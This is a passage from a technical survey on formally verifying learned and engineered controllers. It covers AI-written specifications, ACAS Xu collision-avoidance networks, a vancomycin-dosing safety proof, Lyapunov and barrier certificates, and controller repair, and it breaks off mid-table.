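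ARIA does not yet list a finished, verified controller among the programme's results. In its most detailed example outside cybersecurity, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. The thesis cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But seL4 dates from 2009, long before AI could write such proofs. The best evidence for the thesis is therefore work like that of Cao, Agarwal, Kaashoek and their colleagues.

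### Is the specification now the bottleneck?

This claim can mean that specifications take up most of the human effort, or that they are where the remaining errors are.

The evidence on effort is mixed. An expert wrote six of the seven database specifications in a few days, probably less than a day each. The agents took about as long to write the code and proof, but writing the specifications was nearly all of the human work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the layers of the proof, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. For controllers, the search still fails fairly often. Cao and colleagues' system found no verified answer for 24 of 105 problems, even though it started from a complete specification every time.

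The evidence on errors supports the claim better. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a system that looks for contradictions between a programming task's written description and its tests. One AI agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, a second formalises the tests, and a third writes a connector between the two. Lean then checks a proof that the specification and the tests conflict. In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% of the errors arose in the connector, 20% in the specification, 8% in the formalised tests and none in Lean's proof checking.

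A verdict can be correct even when the formalisation behind it is bad. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 proved conflicts and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one case, a test required the program to raise an error, but the specification had no way to represent errors, so the connector reported a conflict without taking that requirement into account. Lean accepted the proof, which was valid but had no bearing on the test. The audit covered only cases where the system succeeded, so the specifications in the other cases may well be worse.

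Error rates depend heavily on the task. On 187 short, self-contained programming problems, 96.3% of SpecGuard's specifications were provably equivalent to ones that people had written. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on programs with faulty implementations, and only about a quarter of the attempts gave a correct specification. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications with valid syntax than the other two models, but its share of correct ones was only slightly higher, so valid syntax is a poor sign of a correct specification. Newer models may do better.

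People make these mistakes too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification required every element of a program's output to appear in both input lists, with no duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, just as a controller that floods the tank satisfies "never below 3".

One remedy is to translate the specification back into plain English. In Amster and Baker's *claimcheck* (2026), one model does this without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. In the list example, a reader of the translation could notice that the specification doesn't require the output to contain all the shared elements.

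### From software to physical plants

None of these studies measured errors in AI-written specifications for controllers, and their error rates probably do not apply to them. SpecGuard handles only tasks in which a specification relates inputs to outputs, whereas a controller acts repeatedly on a plant that responds. But requirements for a plant are often shorter than those for software. The specification for Cao and colleagues' example consists of two regions and a limit on the controls, so there is less to get wrong than in a specification of a large software library's behaviour.

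The connector errors are more likely to have a counterpart, because someone has to link each variable in a controller's proof to a sensor, with the right units and error bound. Lean cannot check that link, just as it could not check SpecGuard's.

The environment model is the harder problem. Software proofs also need one, but processors come with precise published descriptions. Even so, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of their processor and had to write their own models of its memory and devices. A chemical reactor or a cooling plant has no official model. If a pump responds more slowly than the equations assume, only measurements of the plant can reveal it, not a translation of the equations back into English. The ARIA thesis therefore also includes run-time monitors that compare observations with the model.

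### Tasks with no known short program

Searching for code works only if some reasonably short program does the job well. Such programs exist for scheduling and for many plants with a few state variables and known equations. In perception, labelled images make it possible to score candidate programs automatically, but nobody knows a short program that reliably finds a pedestrian or a runway in a camera image. AI can write the code that trains a network for the task, but the result is a learned controller.

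Similarly, when Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to the AC power-flow problem, AlphaEvolve improved the neural network rather than replacing it with a formula. The improved network found a feasible solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.

Code can still handle the steps after perception. For example, a short, verified program could compute when to brake from the distance to the car ahead. Its proof would need a bound on the error in that distance, just as the tank's proof needed a bound on the gauge's error.

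## Aircraft collision avoidance: replacing a lookup table with neural networks

The engineered rule for keeping large drones away from other aircraft is much larger than Borg's one-line scoring rule. It is a table with 600 million entries, too big for the computers on many aircraft. Engineers tried replacing the table with neural networks, and those networks became one of the most studied examples in neural network verification.

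The table belongs to ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes seven quantities that describe an encounter between the drone carrying it and another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance between them
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds
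- τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The collision avoidance system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without vertical separation. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second).

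### How the table is made

Designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small ones to alerts and to reversals of direction. They also write a model T(s' | s, a) of how likely each next state s' is after advisory a in state s. Dynamic programming then computes a score Q for every state and advisory. As Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain, all scores start at zero and a computer repeatedly applies

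Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) max Q(s', a'),

where R is the immediate reward, the sum runs over all next states, the maximum is over the next advisories a', and γ discounts the future so that the scores settle. The system picks the advisory with the highest score.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. If the risk of a near collision is 1% when flying on and 0.1% when turning, the expected scores are −10 for flying on and −2 for turning, so the table gives an alert to turn. If the risks are 0.1% and 0.05%, the scores are −1 and −1.5, so it gives no alert. The table therefore allows small risks to avoid needless alerts. It is an engineered controller, but nobody derived it from the requirement "never collide".

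The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to 120 million states with five scores each, which takes a little over 2 GB. Modern memory holds that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and the table must be under about 120 MB to fit on older hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues used symmetries in the table to shrink it, but even their smallest version took 173 MB and changed the best advisory in nearly 12% of states.

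### From one network to 45

The same paper describes a 2.4 MB neural network with 600,000 weights, trained to reproduce the table's scores. With ordinary training, the network's scores were accurate, but it often put two close ones in the wrong order. The designers therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that could change which advisory was best. This raised agreement with the table's turn advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

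In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, weighted by how likely each was, replacing the table with the network reduced near collisions from 15.5 to 12.7 per 100,000 encounters and made alerts slightly rarer. The network probably did better because the table treats each situation like the nearest one it has stored, while the network's output varies smoothly between stored situations and it sometimes alerts a little earlier.

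The single network was about 50 times slower than a table lookup. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) addresses this with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Only one runs for any given state, and together they need less than 3 MB.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. This was partly because the table included a penalty that applied only inside a sharply bounded region, and smooth networks reproduce such jumps badly. The designers removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back after the network had run. They also trained the networks to allow for hand-tuned adjustments that the system makes to the scores in operation. The final set had 14.5 near collisions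 per 100,000 encounters, compared with 14.7 for the table, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reversed its advisories slightly more often than the table did.

This case seems well suited to verification because each network is small, with 300 ReLU units and five inputs that have exact physical meanings, and school geometry describes how the aircraft move. The lookup table also provides reference answers for 120 million states, while Aurora and Pensieve had no such list. However, the table gives no exact answers between its grid points. Agreement with it is also only a proxy for the goal of fewer collisions, so where the network and table disagree, the network may be right.

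### A property in symbols

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the 45 networks. They treat each score y as a cost, so the lowest score wins. One requirement concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. COC stands for clear of conflict, and the other labels stand for weak and strong turns to the left and right. In words, the network must not return "clear of conflict".

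Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in 7.8 hours in total.

The proof provides only limited reassurance. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they are within 500 feet in under 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the drone only about 12 feet sideways in that time, so if the two are at the same altitude, a near collision is unavoidable whatever the network returns. The requirement also covers only about one forty-millionth of the network's input range.

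Several other requirements were more informative. In 35 of 36 networks, the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow failed. The designers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the mistake was in the specification. Another failure exposed a real discrepancy with the table. Reluplex timed out on a much broader requirement, that one network never order a strong turn when vertical separation is large. The 2026 competition showed that speed is no longer the obstacle.

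The more basic limitation is that each requirement covers only a single decision. A network could satisfy the head-on requirement by alternating between strong left and strong right turns, and the drone would still fly almost straight ahead. Julian and Kochenderfer call such requirements sanity checks.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the networks. The aircraft start each encounter more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, and Bak and Tran checked for near collisions once a second.

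Their method is backreachability, which starts from the collisions and works back in time:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each cell and each advisory that could have led there, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and discard the states in which it would have given a different advisory.
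4. Repeat until no states remain, or until one lies outside the system's range. In the latter case, there is a candidate path from a legitimate start to a near collision.

The method runs the networks without analyzing their weights, so their size and structure matter little. But the rounding slightly changes the controller, so Bak and Tran replay each candidate path with the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran refine the grid and search again. They proved that this process ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample.

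It usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the two still collide. Low speed alone doesn't make such a collision inevitable. The fastest intruder needs about 50 seconds to cover 60,760 feet. In that time, a drone flying at 100 feet per second, the slowest speed allowed, could turn 90 degrees and end up nearly 4,000 feet to the side of its original course.

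In another, more worrying counterexample, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back into the intruder, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. A simulation study that compares total collisions with and without the system can miss this failure, because the system prevents more collisions than it causes.

In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the network switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as θ jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. If so, the fault lies partly in how people chose to encode the direction. Giving the network x and y coordinates instead would remove the jump.

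Random testing finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 17 near collisions. No near collision in 100 such batches involved a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches contained no near collision at all.

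Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. Even the lower speed, about 1,100 km/h, is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof also applies only to networks that receive rounded inputs, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. A bigger gap is that the aircraft's positions are checked only once a second. At these speeds the aircraft can approach each other by as much as 2,400 feet between checks, and the danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so an intruder could pass through it unnoticed. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time.

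### Working forwards from the start of an encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved safety for two simplified systems that they designed themselves, partly because some of the official ones were not public. HorizontalCAS orders turns, and VerticalCAS orders climbs and descents.

Their method divides all possible states into cells. For each cell, an open-loop verifier finds which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. The equations of motion bound where the aircraft could be a second later, and every cell that overlaps this region counts as reachable. When the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, it is an invariant, like the range of levels in the tank. The guarantee against near collisions therefore has no time limit.

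For HorizontalCAS, this took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 hours of processor time, even with the speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. The proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet. It also checks once a second, but that is harmless here because every moment is within half a second of a check, and the aircraft can approach each other by at most 193 feet in that time.

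The proof fails if the turn rates are even slightly inexact. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks with a smaller penalty for alerts, and the proof then held with errors of 0.2 degrees per second, but the new networks alerted more often. With position errors of up to 5%, the proof failed because in many cells the networks might order either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the drone could keep switching between them. A failed proof doesn't show that a collision is possible, because the method overestimates what can happen.

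Verifying VerticalCAS for intruders in level flight took only 5.5 hours of processor time. The proof held despite large errors in the pilot's acceleration, but failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds. For example, if the intruder is slightly above, the system may order a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier order to climb. The aircraft rises past the intruder, the system reverses its order, and the same thing can happen in the other direction. Adding a hand-written rule that blocks a second reversal made the proof hold again.

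In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues applied a forward analysis to the 45-network design and covered every instant between decisions. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, put both aircraft at the same altitude, and assumed the drone detects the intruder from 8,000 feet away. After about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The rest are undecided, and in most of the difficult ones the intruder approaches from the left or right.

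In work on ACAS sXu, a version for small drones, an open-loop check revealed little about how the whole loop behaved. Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, first tested whether small changes in the inputs would alter the advisory where it should stay the same. One network passed in only 67% of the sampled volume. Yet at fixed speeds, the closed-loop analysis guaranteed a separation of 1,000 feet with the networks, compared with 781 feet with the original table. With turn-rate errors of 0.1 degrees per second, the guarantee fell to 819 feet for the networks and 410 feet for the table, which is below the required 500. These are lower bounds, so they don't prove that the table is worse, but they are good evidence that compression did no harm in these encounters.

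### Deriving the network's specification from a proof

The searches above analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, separate the two. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope already proved safe and checks that the network always chooses an action inside it.

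A simplified vertical encounter shows what such an envelope looks like. An intruder in level flight is h feet above an aircraft that is climbing at v feet per second, and their paths cross in t seconds. If the pilot receives an order to descend at w feet per second and accelerates downwards at a until reaching that rate, the aircraft ends up at least 100 feet below the intruder when

h + wt − (v + w)²/(2a) ≥ 100.

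The envelope permits the order only if this inequality holds. For an order to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, w is 25 feet per second, and a reasonable value for a is 10.7 feet per second squared. If both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, the order is safe with at least 5.2 seconds to go. Once a safe order is in force, following it remains safe, so at least one choice is always permitted.

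Let I(s) mean that state s belongs to the invariant from the envelope's proof, and let C(s, a) mean that the envelope permits advisory a in s. VerSAILLE searches for a state that satisfies

I(s) and not C(s, π(s)),

where π is the network. If there is none, the network never takes the system out of the invariant, so the guarantee holds for unlimited time. This is an open-loop question, like the ones for Reluplex, but here the specification comes out of a system-level proof, so nobody has to guess which properties matter. Methods based on barrier functions also give guarantees without a time limit, but they have to find the safe region first.

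Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot directly handle the squared term in the inequality. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses curved conditions between straight lines, passes the resulting linear conditions to an ordinary verifier, and tests any counterexamples against the exact formula. This test is manageable because each counterexample comes with a small region in which the network is linear.

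The tests covered eight networks for vertical advisories, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", against intruders in level flight. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. For each of these, listing all the failures took 3.7 to 5.5 hours and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions of counterexamples.

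In one of the failures, the aircraft has been ordered to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network changes the order to a descent at the same rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. The inequality shows why reversing this late is dangerous. An aircraft that was climbing at 25 feet per second would be only 33 feet below its starting height after six seconds, whereas it would have been 150 feet above that height if it had kept climbing.

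The unlimited-time guarantee lapses whenever the network advises "clear of conflict". The pilot may do anything after that advisory, so the analysis leaves it out. When the intruder was climbing or descending, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Work | Networks | Conditions | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
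| Bak and Tran | 45 for ACAS Xu | All speeds in the operating range | Near collisions found | Usually under a minute |
| Bak and Tran | The same, with rounded inputs | Drone at 1,000–1,200 ft/s | Proved safe at one-second checks | 32 minutes |
| Clavière and colleagues | 45 for ACAS Xu | 700 and 600 ft/s, same altitude | Proved for 90.3% of starting states | 12 days |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | 40 for HorizontalCAS | 200 and 185 ft/s | Proved safe | 227 processor-hours |
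| Julian and Kochenderfer | 9 for VerticalCAS | Intruder in level flight | Proved safe | 5.5 processor-hours |
| Irfan and colleagues | 50 for ACAS sXu | 186 and 142 ft/s | Proved safe | About 4 hours per network |
| Teuber and colleagues | 8 for vertical advisories | Intruder in level flight | 2 proved safe, 6 unsafe | 17 minutes to 5.5 hours per network |

The results for horizontal advisories seem to conflict mostly because they cover different speeds. Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at HorizontalCAS's 200 and 185 feet per second and proved the 45 networks safe, with rounded inputs, in 61 seconds. The same networks cause collisions when the speeds can vary across the operating range, so a proof at one pair of speeds is weak evidence of safety at other pairs.

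For vertical advisories, the networks that Teuber and colleagues tested have more than twice as many units as VerticalCAS's. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that can arise after an encounter begins, whereas VerSAILLE considers every state in which a safe advisory is in force, including some that the networks might never lead to. Some of its counterexamples may therefore never occur in flight, but identifying which ones would take further analysis.

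None of the horizontal proofs covers an intruder that turns sharply. No such proof can exist for a faster intruder that pursues the drone, because no controller could escape it. "Never a near collision" becomes a usable specification only once someone limits what the intruder may do. The table's designers avoided this problem by assigning probabilities to the intruder's manoeuvres, so their result is a low collision rate, not a guarantee.

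### Keeping part of the table

Because the lookup table already exists, a system can use it alongside the networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) proposes a hybrid that uses the network where it has been proved adequate and the table's entries everywhere else. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that engineers decide before the flight which controller handles each state.

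Memory limits how much of the table can be kept. With 120 MB available and 3 MB used by the networks, there is room for just under 5% of a 2.4 GB table, minus the space the index needs. This might be enough, since the original large network differed from the table in about 2% of states. But a verifier has to approve whole regions at a time, and it will also reject many states near the boundary between two advisories, so more than 2% of the table may have to be kept.

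If "adequate" means agreeing with the table, the hybrid is only as safe as the table, which has not been proven safe either. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier work had shown an original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. Clavière and colleagues suggest instead handing control to a more robust controller in encounters for which the closed-loop proof failed. This addresses safety directly, but it requires a second controller that can handle the difficult encounters, and the table may not be good enough.

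### Standards and current use

The networks remain a research benchmark, and the standard designs use tables. RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation equipment, developed ACAS Xu around a set of lookup tables. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, also uses tables and is an international standard. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a revision of ACAS Xa with TCAS, the older rule-based system, in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Engineers have flown the table version of ACAS sXu, the system for small drones, and in 2020 Irfan and colleagues reported plans to fly the network version.

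The 45 networks approximate an early prototype of the table, so the collisions that Bak and Tran found are not evidence of a fault in the current standard. Researchers still use the example to develop methods for approval, as in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), and to test verifiers. The most recent results from the 2026 competition concern the old open-loop questions and do not address the closed-loop failures.

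*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (2024) proposes training a better policy from scratch instead of compressing the table. Training would include more measurements, more possible actions and encounters with several aircraft. The original policy scores actions for one intruder at a time, and the system then combines the scores. A new policy might well be safer, but there would be no table to fall back on or compare it with, so its designers would need a system-level specification from the start.

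## Drug dosing: proving a learned controller safe when the body is modelled by equations

The amount of a drug in the blood follows a much simpler equation than an encounter between two aircraft. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses that equation to turn a single check on a neural network into a guarantee for any number of doses. The drug is vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too high a concentration can permanently damage the kidneys, and too low a concentration can leave the infection uncured. Hospitals already monitor patients' levels, yet a study cited in the paper found kidney damage in 31.7% of patients.

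### From one dose to any number of doses

The model treats the body as one well-mixed container of volume V. The blood absorbs the drug at a rate set by a constant kₐ and loses it at a rate set by kₑ. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D kₐ (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)) / (V(kₐ − kₑ)).

This rises, peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. With the made-up values kₐ = 0.2 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the peak comes after 6.9 hours and equals D/100. A dose of 1,000 mg then adds at most 10 mg per litre.

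Every 12 hours, the network reads the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses the next dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and it learned by imitating a rule-based doser on 50 simulated patients.

The system-level specification is that the total concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe. An ordinary network verifier cannot check this directly, because it involves exponentials and an unlimited number of doses. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on a single dose that would be enough. If f(c) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration c, the condition is

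c + (peak concentration from the dose f(c)) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe.

The peak rises linearly with the dose, so limiting the peak puts a linear condition on the network's output, which verifiers handle well. In the example, with a limit of 30 mg per litre, the condition is f(c) ≤ 100(30 − c). At a reading of 20, the dose can be up to 1,000 mg.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the moment of a new dose. Every earlier dose has already peaked, so its contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most C_safe − c. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

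This works only if the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. In the example, a patient with no drug in the blood could receive 3,000 mg. If the next dose came after four hours, the reading would be 26.5 and the condition would allow another 348 mg, even though the first dose was still being absorbed. The concentration would then exceed 32.

At the permitted interval, the condition is conservative because it does not account for the drug from earlier doses declining while the new dose takes effect. If a patient has 20 mg per litre in the blood, all of it already absorbed, and receives 1,000 mg, the concentration peaks at 22.5 mg per litre, not 30.

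### What the theorem covers

The network check covers ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40°C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Temperature and white cell count change during treatment, but the check covers every combination of values in these ranges, so the safety proof doesn't require predicting them.

The theorem holds for any suitable values of the constants kₐ, kₑ and V, but the verifier can only run with specific numbers, so a patient with different constants needs a new check. In the training simulation, V depended on the patient's age and weight. Sirman and colleagues left this dependence out of the verified property because it would have made the condition nonlinear.

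The theorem as printed also counts only the doses that the controller gives, not drug already in the blood at the start. The induction extends easily to that case if the earlier drug is past its peak. The equation describes an oral dose, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for infections in the blood because the gut absorbs very little of it. An intravenous dose raises the concentration by at most D/V, so a similar proof would work with a different peak.

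The specification's biggest omission is that it does not require treatment, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network doses because they wanted to demonstrate the proof method.

This particular guarantee does not require verifying the network in advance. The induction works for any doser that meets the condition, which takes one line of arithmetic to check. A pump could therefore cap every proposed dose at 100(30 − c), as a grid operator can check each proposed dispatch. Advance verification is still useful because it shows that the pump would never have to intervene.

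### Carrying the verifier's answer into a proof assistant

Sirman and colleagues wrote the condition once, in the specification language Vehicle, which translates it into queries for the network verifier Marabou and a statement for the proof assistant Rocq. Marabou checks the network, and Rocq checks the induction, including the calculus. VerSAILLE divided the work similarly for aircraft, but it started from a control envelope that had already been verified.

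Marabou's result about the network enters Rocq as an unchecked axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the whole theorem. Sirman and colleagues want Vehicle to pass on a proof that Rocq can check.

One such translation problem arose because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, and Vehicle's way of replacing them was unsound for this condition. They therefore split the condition in two. Up to 99% of the limit, the network must satisfy a slightly stronger version of it. In the last 1%, the network's dose must be smaller than a tiny amount ε, which the proof counts as zero. A real pump would also have to round such doses down to zero.

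### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The proof by induction was short because the concentration has an explicit formula with a single peak. Most controlled systems have no such formula, so engineers look for a certificate, like the function W that a language model proposed in the cluster-scheduling section.

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target state x*, and it falls along every run. If g is the combined map of plant and controller, so that x' = g(x), the conditions are

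V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1.

V then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, so the system settles at x*. In continuous time, with dx/dt = g(x), the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·g(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some positive κ, where the left side is the rate at which V changes.

A barrier function h separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It is zero or positive in a safe region that contains the starting states, and negative at every unsafe state. The condition is

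∇h(x)·g(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some α > 0.

As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the system never crosses the boundary. W was a certificate of this kind.

Both are easy to check for a drug that a pump delivers continuously. Suppose the body removes a tenth of the drug per hour, and the pump raises the concentration at a rate u = max(0, 6 − 0.2c). For c between 0 and 30,

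dc/dt = −0.1c + 6 − 0.2c = −0.3(c − 20).

The target is 20 mg per litre. According to *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, doctors aim for a daily exposure of 400 to 600, measured as the area under the concentration curve divided by the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria. If that concentration is 1 mg per litre, a steady 20 mg per litre gives an exposure of 20 × 24 = 480.

Take V = (c − 20)². It is zero at 20 and positive elsewhere, and

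dV/dt = 2(c − 20) × −0.3(c − 20) = −0.6V.

So V is a Lyapunov function with κ = 0.6, and the distance from the target halves about every 2.3 hours.

For the limit of 30, the barrier function is h = 30 − c. Then dh/dt = 0.3(c − 20) = 3 − 0.3h, which is greater than −0.3h, so the barrier condition holds with α = 0.3. The Lyapunov function proves that the treatment reaches its target, and the barrier function proves that c never exceeds the limit on the way.

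A Lyapunov proof usually covers only part of the region where the controller works. Engineers check the conditions in a box and then take the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside it. In the box from 0 to 30, that set is the range from 10 to 30, because V is symmetric about the target. The controller also works when it starts from 0, but this standard argument doesn't prove it.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

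When the controller is a neural network, the certificate is often a second network, and a program trains the two together. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give the procedure in full:

1. Train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard engineered controller computed from a linear approximation of the plant.
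2. Train the Lyapunov network to satisfy its conditions for that controller.
3. Train both networks together. Every few rounds, a fast gradient search looks for states where V fails to fall and adds them to the training data.
4. Run the verifier over the whole region. If it finds counterexamples, add those too and return to step 3.

The training penalty at a state x is max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ), which is zero when V falls by at least the margin δ. Ledesma Martin and Pauli build their Lyapunov networks so that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, which leaves only the decrease condition to verify. Their examples are a pendulum and a path-following vehicle.

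This loop is not guaranteed to end. Starting from random weights often fails, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same for larger plants, so the learned controller tends to begin as a copy of an engineered one. Training without a verifier is no substitute. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers plants with random noise, pre-training alone did not produce a valid certificate in any case study.

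The verifier also has trouble close to the target, where V is almost zero and can fall only by tiny amounts. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the target unchecked, so they can show that the system comes close to the target but not that it converges to it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers this neighbourhood with a separate calculation. The plant is almost linear near the target, and a bound on its curvature shows how far from the target a proof for the linear approximation remains valid. If that distance does not reach the verified region, the candidate goes back to training.

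Li and colleagues object that networks trained on counterexamples can still be hard to verify, because the training corrects the network only at individual points. They prefer to train directly on the verifier's worst-case bounds, as Canopy did for congestion control. This made verification five times faster for a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane.

### Repairing a controller that fails

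If a finished controller fails verification, blocking its last action before an accident is often too late to prevent the accident, as it was with the spare chiller. Retraining can also correct earlier actions, but it changes the whole controller and may cause new failures.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs a learned controller by changing only the decisions that matter for safety. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite grid of cells and take one fixed action in each. Such a controller can be trained by gradient descent, like a neural network, and then compiled into a logic circuit, where engineers can change the action for a single cell exactly.

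ReachECO works forward in time, computing which states the system can reach. When an unsafe state becomes reachable, it searches for a different action in the cell just before. If no action there helps, it moves back another step and searches for one that keeps the system safe for a step longer. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then searches for one set of changes that satisfies all of them. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. ReachECO may return "unknown", but if it returns a repaired controller, the proof covers every starting state in the given range.

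On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired five controllers and verified them as safe for unlimited time, taking about 19 seconds for each. It used only the information that a collision is unsafe. The only repair it considered was full braking, because searching over more actions was too slow for a problem of this size. The repairs changed about 13% of the controllers' decisions, and the average reward across the five rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A retraining method that used the same safety information produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

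In another case, a simulated car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells contained a rare real failure or the verifier had overestimated what the car could do. Either way, a small change to rarely used cells is worth making to obtain a proof.

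### How the cost grows with the number of state variables

A verifier that cuts each variable's range into ten pieces has 100 cells to check for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Good tools avoid most of these checks by splitting only where necessary, but the number of state variables still limits them. *Training with Hard Constraints* reaches five state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as their most important open problem.

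Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Closing the Loop*, which tests their tool, CLIPPER, and five others on twelve standard closed-loop problems. These tools compute which states the system can reach over a fixed number of steps, so a positive result covers only those steps.

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
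| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation (first controller) | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No result | No result |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
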